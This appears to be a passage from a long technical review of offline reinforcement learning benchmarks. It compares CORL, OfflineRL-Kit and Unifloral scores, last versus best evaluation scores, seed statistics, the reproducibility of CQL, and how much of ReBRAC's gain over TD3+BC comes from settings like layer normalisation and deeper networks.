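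The d3rlpy benchmark uses ten seeds per dataset, more than most, and prints earlier published scores beside its own. Its developers call the discrepancies trivial because many of the earlier scores came from three or four seeds and some had no standard deviation. Some of the discrepancies are too large to dismiss this way. On walker2d-medium, AWAC scored 65.6 against a published 30.1, and the standard error of the d3rlpy score is under 4 points. Either noise in the published score explains nearly all of the 35.5-point gap, or the two implementations differ in a way that affects the score.

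### What each method got

Tarasov and colleagues trained most methods for a million steps, with four seeds per dataset. They trained SAC-N and EDAC for three million steps, as in the methods' original paper, except on AntMaze, where they used one million. They trained Decision Transformer for 50 passes through each dataset, although its list of settings gives 100,000 steps, usually with batches of 4,096.

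CORL evaluated most methods every 5,000 steps, or every 50,000 on AntMaze. Each evaluation ran ten episodes on locomotion and Adroit tasks and 100 on Maze2D and AntMaze. The experiments took about 5,000 GPU-hours.

The library's current maintainers, corl-team, list the scores for each dataset in the repository's README. The averages below come from the last scores. The final column gives each of the four domains equal weight, rather than each of the 30 datasets.

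| Method | Locomotion (9 datasets) | Maze2D (3) | AntMaze (6) | Adroit (12) | All 30 datasets | Four domains, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 96.8 | 78.4 | 59.4 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| AWAC | 79.4 | 121.9 | 18.6 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 61.9 | 59.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 73.8 | 28.5 | 18.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 42.4 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 141.3 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 44.2 | 59.3 |
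| EDAC | 92.9 | 82.6 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| 10% cloning | 69.3 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 42.7 | 43.1 | 36.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 50.4 | 1.1 | 17.2 | 48.2 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 33.7 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 37.6 | 41.0 |
| TD3+BC | 76.4 | 62.0 | 19.3 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 42.0 |

### The winner depends on the domain

EDAC scores highest on locomotion, SAC-N on Maze2D, and ReBRAC on AntMaze and Adroit. A paper that tested only on locomotion, as many do, would rank EDAC first, but EDAC's final policies never reached the goal on any AntMaze dataset. ReBRAC leads overall because it has no comparable failure. Four of the CORL library's five authors also wrote the ReBRAC paper. This does not invalidate ReBRAC's score, but they know its settings better than anyone else.

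In the 2022 version, which had no Adroit datasets and only three from AntMaze, SAC-N led with an average of 78.9. A year later it was fifth with 44.2, although its locomotion scores had not changed. TD3+BC fell further. It beat behavioural cloning by 30.6 points in 2022 and finished 0.8 points behind it in 2023.

TD3+BC's last place depends on how many Adroit datasets are in the average. They make up 12 of the 30, and cloning scores between 105 and 127 on the four with expert data, where a policy only needs to copy the data. TD3+BC scores 122.5 on the expert pen dataset but almost nothing on the other three. Without these four datasets, TD3+BC would average 38.1 and cloning 26.5. If the four domains have equal weight, TD3+BC leads cloning by 12.8 points. So it would be wrong to conclude from the overall average that TD3+BC is generally no better than cloning, though TD3+BC does fail badly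 on some data that cloning handles easily.

AWAC's tie with IQL is more surprising, because recent comparisons, including the one between ROMI and MOBILE, often leave AWAC out. The tie depends on a single dataset, maze2d-large, where AWAC scores 215.5 and IQL 61.7. Without it, AWAC's average falls to 56.7, while IQL's stays at 61.9. AWAC is still close enough to be a useful baseline, particularly on Adroit and Maze2D, but it is much weaker than IQL on AntMaze.

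### Last scores and best scores

CORL publishes a second set of tables with the best scores. corl-team warns that the two sets "differ by a significant margin" and that papers don't always make clear which set they report.

| Method and data | Last score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-N, hopper-medium | 40.8 | 101.8 |
| EDAC, hopper-medium | 101.7 | 103.3 |
| TD3+BC, maze2d-large | 97.1 | 197.6 |
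| SAC-N, locomotion average | 83.5 | 95.6 |
| ReBRAC, locomotion average | 89.7 | 93.0 |
| TD3+BC, locomotion average | 76.4 | 84.8 |

On hopper-medium, EDAC beats SAC-N by 61 points on the last score but by less than two on the best, so SAC-N found good policies during training but no longer had them at the end. Across the locomotion datasets, ReBRAC leads SAC-N by 6.2 points on the last score but trails by 2.6 on the best.

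Comparing one algorithm's best score with another's last score can make the first look better when it isn't. TD3+BC's best score on locomotion is 8.4 points above its last score. A researcher who renamed TD3+BC, reported its best score and copied last scores for the baselines would appear to have beaten both TD3+BC and IQL.

A method's best score also depends on how many times it is evaluated. Training for a million steps with an evaluation every 5,000 gives 200 evaluations. SAC-N and EDAC had 300 outside AntMaze, while Decision Transformer, evaluated every five passes, had ten. With 5-point evaluation noise, the best of ten evaluations would be nearly 8 points too high, and the best of 300 about 14 points too high.

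Picking the best policy requires running every candidate in the environment. At 200 evaluations of ten episodes each, this takes 2,000 episodes per training run, which would defeat the purpose of offline learning on a real robot or power grid. Someone who trains for a million steps and deploys the resulting policy gets the last score.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, documented the same problem in online reinforcement learning on Atari games. The published result for one method, CURL, used the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored CURL's baseline, DER, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result.

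They also argue that training N policies and keeping the best is a different algorithm, which itself needs several independent trials, so the fact that a user could do this does not justify taking the maximum across several runs. An offline user would also need a way to recognise the best policy without testing it.

Best scores are still useful for diagnosis. The gap for SAC-N on hopper-medium indicates that a better stopping rule could raise its score by up to 61 points, but EDAC's by almost nothing. Tarasov and colleagues publish both kinds of score to show each method's potential and its tendency to overfit.

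### How much four seeds can tell

TD3+BC's last score on hopper-medium-replay is 64.4 ± 21.5 over four seeds. The 21.5 is a standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied between the four runs. A confidence interval would instead estimate a range for the average score over unlimited seeds.

The 2022 paper prints 24.8 instead of 21.5 for the same average. The two figures differ by exactly the factor that results from dividing the squared deviations by three instead of four, and dividing by three is the usual choice when estimating the spread of all possible runs from four of them. With 24.8, the standard error is $24.8/\sqrt{4} = 12.4$. For four runs, a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way, so it is

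$$64.4 \pm 3.18 \times 12.4 = 64.4 \pm 39.5$$

or about 25 to 104. The averages of all nine other methods on this dataset lie inside that range, from cloning at 29.8 to SAC-N at 100.3.

This does not show that the methods are equally good, because comparing two methods requires an interval for the difference between them. TD3+BC beats cloning by 34.6 points here, with an interval from about −5 to 74, so the data favour TD3+BC but do not quite rule out a tie. Narrowing the interval for TD3+BC's own average to ±5 points would take nearly 100 seeds.

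Averages over many datasets are much steadier, because chance errors partly cancel. If all runs are treated as independent, the standard error of TD3+BC's locomotion average is about 1.6 points. Over the 30 datasets, ReBRAC's lead of 14.0 points over AWAC has a standard error of about 1.9, so seed noise can't explain it. The gaps of 0.1 points between AWAC and IQL and 0.8 points between cloning and TD3+BC are both within the noise. AWAC's scores also changed between the two versions of CORL, although its printed settings did not. Its hopper-medium score fell from 69.3 to 63.0, but its locomotion average moved by less than half a point.

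The interval above assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they often do not. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained two online algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. Only about 32 percent of the results passed a statistical test for a bell curve. On one task, 30 percent of the runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is sensible with 100 runs, but with four runs that range would be close to the gap between the worst and best scores.

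Tanaka and Mahmood consider this variation less important offline, where a bad training run does no damage. That is true only until the policy is deployed. Someone who cannot test policies before deployment cannot tell a failed run from a good one, and the average over seeds is a poor guide to how the single policy they use will perform. For them, the spread of 21.5 points matters more than the interval for the mean. Running more seeds would give a better estimate of the spread but would not reduce it.

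### Performance profiles and probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues propose two tools that use every run instead of one average per method. A performance profile gives the share of runs that score above a threshold $\tau$, for every value of $\tau$:

$$\text{profile}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs that score above } \tau}{M \times N}$$

Here $M$ is the number of datasets and $N$ the number of runs on each. A method whose curve is above another's everywhere is better at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the score a user needs.

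AWAC and IQL have nearly the same mean but different performance profiles, as even the dataset averages in CORL's README show. IQL fails less often, scoring above 25 on 24 of the 30 datasets compared with AWAC's 20, while AWAC has slightly more high scores, with 12 datasets above 80 compared with IQL's 11. A full profile would use the 120 individual runs of each method. Agarwal and colleagues prefer individual runs to averages because averages hide failed runs and give a noisier curve.

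The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of method X beats a random run of method Y on a randomly chosen dataset. On one dataset, $N$ runs of X and $K$ runs of Y form $NK$ pairs. If X's run has the higher score in $W$ of these pairs and $T$ of them are ties, the estimate is

$$\frac{W + T/2}{NK}$$

If X scores 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a dataset, and Y scores 40, 55, 65 and 75, X wins 10 of the 16 pairs, so the estimated probability that X beats Y is 0.625. The final figure is the average over all datasets, and 0.5 means that neither method is more likely to win.

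One extreme dataset can't dominate this measure. AWAC's 154-point lead on maze2d-large adds 5.1 points to its overall mean relative to IQL's, but counts here as at most one win in 30. IQL has the higher average score on 18 of the 30 datasets. The measure's weakness is that it ignores the size of an improvement. A method that is half a point better in every run gets a probability of 1, the same as one that is 50 points better. The measure therefore works best alongside a mean.

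When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published results on Procgen, a set of procedurally generated games, they found that several claimed improvements were only 50 to 70 percent likely. In one pair of methods, the supposedly better one had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of outperforming the other.

Both measures need intervals too. Agarwal and colleagues compute them by bootstrapping. They repeatedly resample each task's runs with replacement, recalculate the measure and see how much it varies. On Atari, this gave good intervals for aggregate scores with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three. CORL has only four seeds, so bootstrap intervals from its logs would probably be somewhat too narrow as well. Still, the logs make the calculation possible, which a printed table of means does not.

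### Unequal budgets and uneven tuning

More careful statistics cannot correct for differences in how the methods were trained. EDAC beats ReBRAC by 3.2 points on locomotion, but it trained for three times as many steps. As a partial check, readers can look up the scores of EDAC and SAC-N at one million steps in the public logs. The printed settings for both methods include no learning-rate decay, so a million-step run should closely match the first third of the longer one. This check would not work for IQL because its learning rate follows a cosine schedule.

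The tuning is also uneven, because Tarasov and colleagues mostly took each method's settings from its original paper or code. TD3+BC uses the same settings on all 30 datasets. SAC-N uses 10 critics on HalfCheetah, 20 on Walker2d, and 200 or 500 on Hopper, depending on the dataset. IQL has separate settings for AntMaze and for several Hopper datasets. For CQL, which has proved hard to reproduce, Tarasov and colleagues state that their Adroit settings are suboptimal, so its average of 1.5 there is weak evidence about the algorithm. TD3+BC's 10.4 on Adroit may likewise reflect its fixed settings more than the method. The benchmark therefore measures each algorithm together with its original tuning, which was far more extensive for some algorithms than for others.

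Tinkoff AI, the research group that released CORL, lists the original repository as a public archive last updated in August 2023. corl-team maintain a copy that they describe as active and supported. Papers still cite CORL, including *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Variance-Averse $n$-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026). But the newest method in its offline tables is ReBRAC, from 2023. All ten methods are model-free, so researchers who want to compare a method like ROMI with MOBILE have to get their baselines elsewhere.

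## One baseline with many scores: CQL across codebases

CORL, OfflineRL-Kit and Unifloral all include CQL, but its score on hopper-medium is 59.1 in CORL, 53.0 in the ROMI paper's run of OfflineRL-Kit, and 7.6 in Unifloral. A new method that scored 57 would lose to the CORL version and beat the other two. Some of this spread comes from choices that the name "CQL" doesn't specify, and some probably comes from a fault in one implementation.

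### The penalty and its settings

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present CQL as an addition of fewer than 20 lines to a standard algorithm. In the most common version, the value function is trained to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

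The first term is the penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, and the second is the usual fit to the target $y$. The logarithm of the summed exponentials acts as a soft maximum over all actions. Suppose a state has three possible actions, each with an estimated value of 10, and the data contain only one of them. The soft maximum is $10 + \log 3 \approx 11.1$, so the bracket equals 1.1. If the estimate for one of the actions missing from the data rises to 20, the bracket grows to about 10, and training pushes down mainly on that estimate.

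Kumar and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a large enough $\alpha$ makes the estimated value of the current policy a lower bound on its true value. The required $\alpha$ falls as the dataset grows, but it also depends on constants that are unknown for real tasks, so in practice researchers tune $\alpha$.

The right $\alpha$ also depends on reward scale. If rewards were ten times larger, values would be too. The squared error would grow a hundredfold but the penalty only about tenfold, so the same $\alpha$ would have about a tenth of the effect. A codebase that rescales rewards therefore changes the penalty's strength even if it keeps the published $\alpha$. Tarasov and colleagues use an $\alpha$ of 10 on locomotion and Maze2D, 5 on AntMaze and 1 on Adroit.

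Another version adjusts $\alpha$ during training. It replaces the penalty with $\alpha(\text{bracket} - \tau)$, where $\tau$ is a chosen gap. It raises $\alpha$ when the bracket exceeds $\tau$ and lowers it otherwise. CORL does this on Maze2D ($\tau = 5$) and AntMaze ($\tau = 0.8$), but keeps $\alpha$ fixed on locomotion and Adroit.

A robot's actions are continuous, so a program has to estimate the soft maximum from a sample instead of summing over every action. CORL samples ten actions. If one action in a hundred has a badly inflated value, ten uniform draws miss it about 90 percent of the time. Implementers also choose which distribution to sample from and whether to correct for that choice. Kumar and colleagues note that the estimate has high variance when actions have many dimensions. They find that another variant, which papers may also call CQL, can be more stable in that case. It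 replaces the soft maximum with a weighted average over the previous policy's actions.

The remaining choices affect CQL's score but are not specific to it. They include the number of network layers, the two learning rates, and whether the value target includes soft actor-critic's bonus for random behaviour, which CORL switches off.

### Nine datasets, three codebases

The table shows the last and best scores from CORL's README, the million-step rerun by Qiao and colleagues, and the reproduction table of Jackson and colleagues. The first two sources use the v2 datasets. Jackson and colleagues compare their scores with CORL's, so they presumably use v2 too.

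| Dataset | CORL, last | CORL, best | OfflineRL-Kit, ROMI paper's rerun | Unifloral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 47.0 | 47.6 | 47.0 | 63.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 45.0 | 46.4 | 45.3 | 55.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 95.6 | 97.0 | 75.6 | 66.1 |
| hopper-medium | 59.1 | 70.8 | 53.0 | 7.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 95.1 | 101.6 | 88.7 | 103.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 99.3 | 112.8 | 105.9 | 12.2 |
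| walker2d-medium | 80.8 | 84.8 | 73.4 | 87.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 73.1 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 109.6 | 111.6 | 107.9 | 88.9 |
| Total | 704.6 | 762.2 | 678.6 | 563.9 |

CORL's last scores and those from the OfflineRL-Kit rerun differ by at most 9 points on eight of the nine datasets and by 20 points on halfcheetah-medium-expert. CORL's four seeds varied by less than a point on that dataset, so chance in CORL's runs does not explain the gap. Qiao and colleagues report no spread for CQL, so we can't tell whether one or two of their runs failed.

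IQL is a useful control because the same sources report its scores. Its totals over these nine datasets are 684.1 in the ROMI paper's rerun, 709.8 in Unifloral, 713.0 in OfflineRL-Kit's README and 734.7 in CORL, a range of 51 points. CQL's total in OfflineRL-Kit's README is 723.2, so its range is 159 points with Unifloral and 45 without it. If Unifloral is excluded, CQL's locomotion totals therefore vary no more than IQL's.

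The AntMaze scores are less reassuring. CORL has separate files for purely offline training and for offline training followed by online fine-tuning. Both versions of CQL first train offline for a million steps, so their scores at that point should be about the same. On antmaze-umaze-diverse, however, CQL scores 37.3 in the offline file and 9.5 in the fine-tuning file, a difference of more than four standard errors. On antmaze-large-diverse, the offline score is lower, at 20.5 compared with 35.5. The averages over all six mazes, 50.7 and 48.4, hide most of these differences. So even within CORL, CQL doesn't have a single score on these mazes.

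The original CQL paper's scores also need a version label. On the method's project page, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline RL*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues say they have updated the paper's results to be compatible with D4RL's v2 environments, and they link to code and training logs. "CQL's published score" can therefore mean a figure from before or after that update, and the two do not belong in the same column.

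### Settings that did not carry over

Tarasov and colleagues started from the published settings and found that CQL performed worse than claimed on most tasks. They had to tune it "a lot" in each domain. AntMaze needed five hidden layers in the critics, but that depth lowered performance on other tasks, so they used three elsewhere. They call CQL extremely sensitive to settings and implementation details, and cite two earlier papers that mention the problem. They also point to discussion threads about it in the public repositories for the original CQL code, CORL, and the independent reimplementation that CORL's version builds on.

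Some settings also failed to transfer between JAX and PyTorch, two frameworks for training neural networks. When Tarasov and colleagues used settings from JAX implementations in CORL, which uses PyTorch, they sometimes got much lower scores, for example with CQL on Adroit and IQL on Hopper.

The mathematics is the same in both frameworks, so the cause must be something outside the listed settings. One candidate is weight initialisation. By default, PyTorch draws a layer's initial weights with a standard deviation about 1.7 times smaller than Flax, a common library for JAX. The difference compounds over several layers, so networks with the same depth, width and learning rate can start with value estimates on different scales, and CQL's penalty depends on that scale. Tarasov and colleagues do not isolate the cause, and this explanation is untested. Giving both versions the same initial weights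 would be an easy way to test it.

CORL's weak Adroit results may come from this problem. CQL's final policies score −0.3 on door-expert, but the best score during training averages 59.5. CQL evidently learns part of the task in this code and then loses that ability, so a poor choice of settings is a more likely cause than a basic inability to handle the task.

Finding better settings for CQL takes a lot of compute. When Jackson and colleagues timed a million training steps on one GPU, CQL took 180 minutes in CORL and 204 in OfflineRL-Kit, while TD3+BC took 43 and 56. Trying eight CQL configurations with four seeds on each of nine datasets would take 864 GPU-hours in CORL if every run took 180 minutes. Researchers proposing a new method have little reason to use that much compute on a baseline they hope to beat.

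### What "reproduced" can mean

In its weakest sense, "reproducibility" means only that a paper describes its method in enough detail for someone else to try it. NeurIPS accepted the CQL paper in 2020 and published its reviews, one of which contains the line "Reproducibility: Yes". The reviewer probably meant it in this weak sense, since reviewers seldom rerun experiments.

Tarasov and colleagues use a stronger standard. They conclude that their implementations closely match the reference results where these exist, and sometimes exceed them. For CQL, they achieved this by changing the settings, which shows that some version of CQL can reach such scores, but not that the published settings do. Scores reached this way are also weaker evidence that the code is correct, because tuning can compensate for an error. For example, if a bug halves the penalty, a search over $\alpha$ will settle on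 twice the value.

Jackson and colleagues state that their reimplementations match the performance of prior ones, citing CORL. Their table has 150 scores, for ten methods on 15 locomotion datasets. CORL has corresponding scores for only 63 of them, because it includes no model-based methods and no scores on the "random" and "expert" locomotion data. The next table compares those 63.

| Method | Datasets within 5 points of CORL | Average gap, ignoring sign | Largest gap |
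|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 8 of 9 | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Behavioural cloning | 8 of 9 | 2.8 | 9.1 |
| TD3+BC | 7 of 9 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| IQL | 8 of 9 | 3.9 | 23.9 |
| EDAC | 6 of 9 | 5.7 | 18.3 |
| SAC-N | 7 of 9 | 6.8 | 34.4 |
| CQL | 0 of 9 | 26.3 | 87.1 |

For the other six methods, 44 of 54 scores are within 5 points, and some of the exceptions are on datasets where runs vary widely. The claim is fair for most of the table but wrong for CQL.

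CQL scores 7.6 on hopper-medium, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over five seeds. All the runs did about equally badly, so bad luck cannot explain the result. The score corresponds to a return of about 227, compared with about 1,790 for behavioural cloning in the same table. The small spread shows that the result is repeatable, but it does not rule out a bug.

COMBO's Hopper scores look just as wrong. It gets 3.1 on hopper-medium and 2.8 on hopper-medium-expert, where cloning gets 55.7 and 53.6. COMBO uses CQL's penalty, so the two could share a fault, but that would not explain the gap on hopper-medium-replay, where CQL gets 103.0 and COMBO only 28.1.

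### A penalty that may be too weak

Unifloral's CQL scores follow the pattern that an overly weak penalty would produce. They are higher than CORL's on all three medium-replay datasets and lower on all three medium-expert ones. On pure expert data, Unifloral's CQL scores 3.3, 1.4 and 2.4, while behavior cloning scores at least 93. Replay data contain many poor actions and their consequences, which keep the value function roughly accurate even with a weak penalty. Expert data contain few such actions, so the penalty has to prevent overestimates there.

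The halfcheetah-medium scores support the same conclusion. CQL scores 47.0 in both CORL and the OfflineRL-Kit rerun, not far above cloning's 42.4, as one would expect if the penalty keeps the policy close to the data. In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue that CQL is too cautious because penalising unseen actions makes the estimated values drop sharply at the edge of the data, which blocks improvements just beyond it. Their method instead gives those actions a target close to the value of the best action the behaviour policy might take. Unifloral's CQL scores 63.9 and has clearly moved further from the data, so it would be hard to call that implementation too cautious.

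Running the same code with $\alpha$ set to zero could test the explanation. If the scores barely change, the penalty has almost no effect. Unsuitable hyperparameters could produce the same results as a programming error, and the paper lists hyperparameters for five other methods but not for CQL.

In the April 2025 version of the paper, Jackson and colleagues do not explain the Hopper scores, but they leave CQL out of their unified algorithm because "its substandard performance does not justify its complexity". In CORL, CQL does about as well as TD3+BC, which they include. TD3+BC's simplicity and speed may justify that choice, but CORL's scores do not support the claim that CQL performs worse. If Unifloral's CQL is faulty, its scores reflect a problem with the code and are weak evidence about the algorithm.

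### How the choice of score changes a gain

ROMI's total over the nine datasets is 861.0. Its lead over CQL depends on which CQL total stands next to it.

| Source of CQL's scores | CQL total | ROMI's lead | Lead per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfflineRL-Kit, README | 723.2 | 137.8 | 15.3 |
| CORL, last scores | 704.6 | 156.4 | 17.4 |
| OfflineRL-Kit, ROMI paper's rerun | 678.6 | 182.4 | 20.3 |
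| Unifloral | 563.9 | 297.1 | 33.0 |

ROMI's lead over CQL more than doubles from the first row to the last, although ROMI's score is the same in every row. Qiao and colleagues' own rerun falls between these extremes. ROMI beats CQL's total by a wide margin in every row.

ROMI's margin over CQL varies more on individual datasets. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, ROMI leads by 8.9 points with CORL's CQL score and by 28.9 with the rerun. On hopper-medium-replay, it leads by 6.9 with CORL's score but trails by 1.0 with Unifloral's.

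When methods score closer together, which one has the higher total can also depend on the source. IQL trails CQL by 10.2 points in OfflineRL-Kit's README but leads by 5.5 in the ROMI paper's rerun of the same library. A paper introducing IQL today could accurately cite either result. An improvement over CQL of less than about 5 points per dataset is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also shows that its CQL baseline is strong.

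### What a reproduction check should contain

A useful check starts with an exact target, defined by its source, dataset version, number of training steps, and whether it is the last or the best score. CORL alone reports both 59.1 and 70.8 for CQL on hopper-medium.

The tolerance should be set before the runs start, and the check should require evidence that the scores match, not just the absence of a significant difference. Unifloral's EDAC scores 52.2 on halfcheetah-medium with a standard deviation of 28.0, while CORL's scores 67.7. The gap is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true gap of 30 points. A stricter rule would require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within, say, 5 points of zero. Even when the two averages are identical, this takes at least eight seeds per implementation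 if the standard deviation across seeds is 5 points, and about 70 if it is 15. On such noisy datasets, a wider tolerance is the only practical option, and the paper should state it.

A check should also report each dataset separately. Unifloral's CQL scores are on average 15.6 points below CORL's, but the mean absolute difference is 26.3 points because gains on some datasets partly offset losses on others. On medium-replay data, Unifloral's CQL scores 6 to 10 points above CORL's, so a check limited to that data would probably have passed it. For a method whose main component is a penalty on unseen actions, the check should include narrow data, such as expert demonstrations, where the penalty matters most. Comparing the method with cloning on that data is a quick way to spot problems. If an algorithm designed to improve on cloning scores 1.4 where cloning scores 109.5, its code needs inspection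 before it is compared with a new method.

The first run should use the published settings unchanged, and the paper should report the result even if it is poor. Any tuned result should go in a separate column, with the number of configurations tried. For CQL, the reported settings should include $\alpha$ or the gap $\tau$, the number and source of the sampled actions, the network depth, any reward rescaling, and the framework and its initialisation method.

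Some errors will still get through, so corrections should be easy to see. In February 2024, Lyu and colleagues added a dated note to their 2022 paper, next to an equation that contained a mistake. They named the person who found it and stated that the correction has only a marginal influence on the theory and none on the practical algorithm. A note about a faulty baseline should also list the comparisons that used that baseline, so that readers know which reported gains to recalculate.

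## Default settings that pass for algorithmic gains: TD3+BC and ReBRAC

A new method can beat correctly implemented baselines because it has better settings. ReBRAC, a well-documented case, averages 72.2 over 36 D4RL datasets, while TD3+BC averages 58.3 with its penalty tuned for each dataset. But TD3+BC's objective reaches 71.5 with ReBRAC's other settings, such as deeper networks and layer normalisation, so nearly all of the gain comes from choices that TD3+BC could also have used.

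### The TD3+BC objective

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out to make an online algorithm work offline with as few changes as possible. TD3's policy $\pi$ maximises only the estimated value $Q(s,\pi(s))$. With the cloning term, the objective becomes:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

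If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance from the recorded action $a$ in one dimension is at most 4, while value estimates can reach the hundreds. Dividing the value term by the average absolute value of $Q$ keeps it in balance with the squared distance whatever the reward scale. Fujimoto and Gu set $\alpha$ to 2.5 after trying five values from 1 to 4 on two Hopper datasets. They also normalised the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and left the rest of TD3 unchanged.

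In the TD3+BC paper, TD3+BC scored a total of 979.3 on 15 locomotion datasets (v0). CQL totalled 764.3 and Fisher-BRC, which builds its critic around a learned model of the behaviour policy, totalled 974.6, both rerun with their original authors' code. A million steps took 39 minutes for TD3+BC, over two hours for Fisher-BRC and over four for CQL. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline, so its settings affect many comparisons.

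### What CQL and Fisher-BRC changed besides the algorithm

CQL and Fisher-BRC both start from soft actor-critic. Fujimoto and Gu examined each method's code and settings and separated the changes that define the algorithm from those that do not. They found more non-defining changes than a reader of the two methods' papers might expect.

| Implementation change | CQL | Fisher-BRC | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
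| Hidden layers | 3 instead of 2 | 3 instead of 2 | unchanged |
| Policy's learning rate | 0.00003 instead of 0.0003 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Bonus for random behaviour in the value target | removed | removed | TD3 has none |
| Cloning before the main training | 40,000 steps | none | none |
| Action taken in tests | best of ten samples, as rated by the critic | unchanged | unchanged |
| Rewards | unchanged | 5 added to each | unchanged |
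| State features | unchanged | unchanged | normalised |

Some of these can matter a great deal. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 5 per step raises the value of never falling by up to 500, which gives a Hopper agent a strong incentive to stay upright.

When Fujimoto and Gu removed the implementation changes and kept the algorithmic ones, scores fell sharply on many datasets. They call the losses "huge" and show them in a bar chart without printed scores. Because they removed the changes together, the results don't show which ones mattered. Retuning the stripped-down versions might also have recovered part of the loss. Fujimoto and Gu accept that the changes could carry over to new tasks without further tuning. But neither paper mentions using separate tasks for tuning and testing, so they assume the changes were chosen with D4RL in mind.

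They then tested state normalisation, their own extra change. Adding it to CQL and Fisher-BRC had little effect, and removing it from TD3+BC lowered performance only slightly on most datasets. Normalisation hurt performance on AntMaze, so they switched it off for those datasets. They did not run the reverse experiment, giving TD3+BC the deeper networks that its rivals used.

### ReBRAC's penalties and settings

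Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran that experiment and several others. Their method, ReBRAC, has this policy objective and value target:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - \beta_1(\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q(s',a') - \beta_2(a'-\hat a')^2\big)$$

Here $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state and $\hat a'$ is the recorded one. Both penalties come from BRAC, a 2019 framework that weighted them equally. ReBRAC tunes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately. Its policy objective uses a normalised $Q$, as TD3+BC does, so dividing the TD3+BC objective by $\alpha$ gives ReBRAC's policy objective with $\beta_1 = 1/\alpha$. The default $\alpha$ of 2.5 corresponds to a $\beta_1$ of 0.4. If $\beta_2$ is zero, the two methods have the same objective.

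The remaining changes are settings. ReBRAC's networks have three hidden layers instead of two. Its critics use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer to a common mean and spread. This stops activations from growing without limit for actions far from the data, which limits how extreme their estimated values can become. On locomotion, ReBRAC uses a batch size of 1,024 and a learning rate of 0.001, compared with TD3+BC's 256 and 0.0003.

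On AntMaze, Tarasov and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999. The goal may be 1,000 steps away, and at that distance a factor of 0.99 shrinks the reward to 0.00004 of its size, while 0.999 shrinks it to 0.37. They also multiplied AntMaze rewards by 100 and lowered the learning rate to 0.0001.

Earlier methods had already used most of these settings. Tarasov and colleagues checked earlier methods for five of the changes: deeper networks, layer normalisation, larger batches, separate penalties and an adjusted discount factor. TD3+BC had none of them, CQL and EDAC had only the deeper networks, and SAC-RND, from 2023, had all five. Papers that compared a newer method with TD3+BC often also compared newer settings with older ones.

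### What each change contributes

Tarasov and colleagues chose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for each dataset using four seeds, then removed one feature at a time and trained with four new seeds. They also reimplemented TD3+BC in the same code, ran it with its default settings, tuned its penalty, and added ReBRAC's settings to it one by one. The scores are the final ones after a million training steps.

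| Method | Locomotion (18 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Adroit (12) | All 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| – without the critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| – with one weight for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| – without the third layer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 | 61.9 |
| – without layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |
| – with batches of 256 | 75.9 | as above | as above | – |
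| – with a discount factor of 0.99 | as above | 21.0 | as above | – |
| – without the policy penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| TD3+BC, default | 63.4 | 18.5 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| TD3+BC, tuned penalty | 71.8 | 27.9 | 53.5 | 58.3 |
| – with a third layer | 71.2 | 44.1 | 56.4 | 61.9 |
| – with layer normalisation | 71.4 | 35.6 | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| – with larger batches | 14.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| – with a discount factor of 0.999 | – | 17.5 | – | – |

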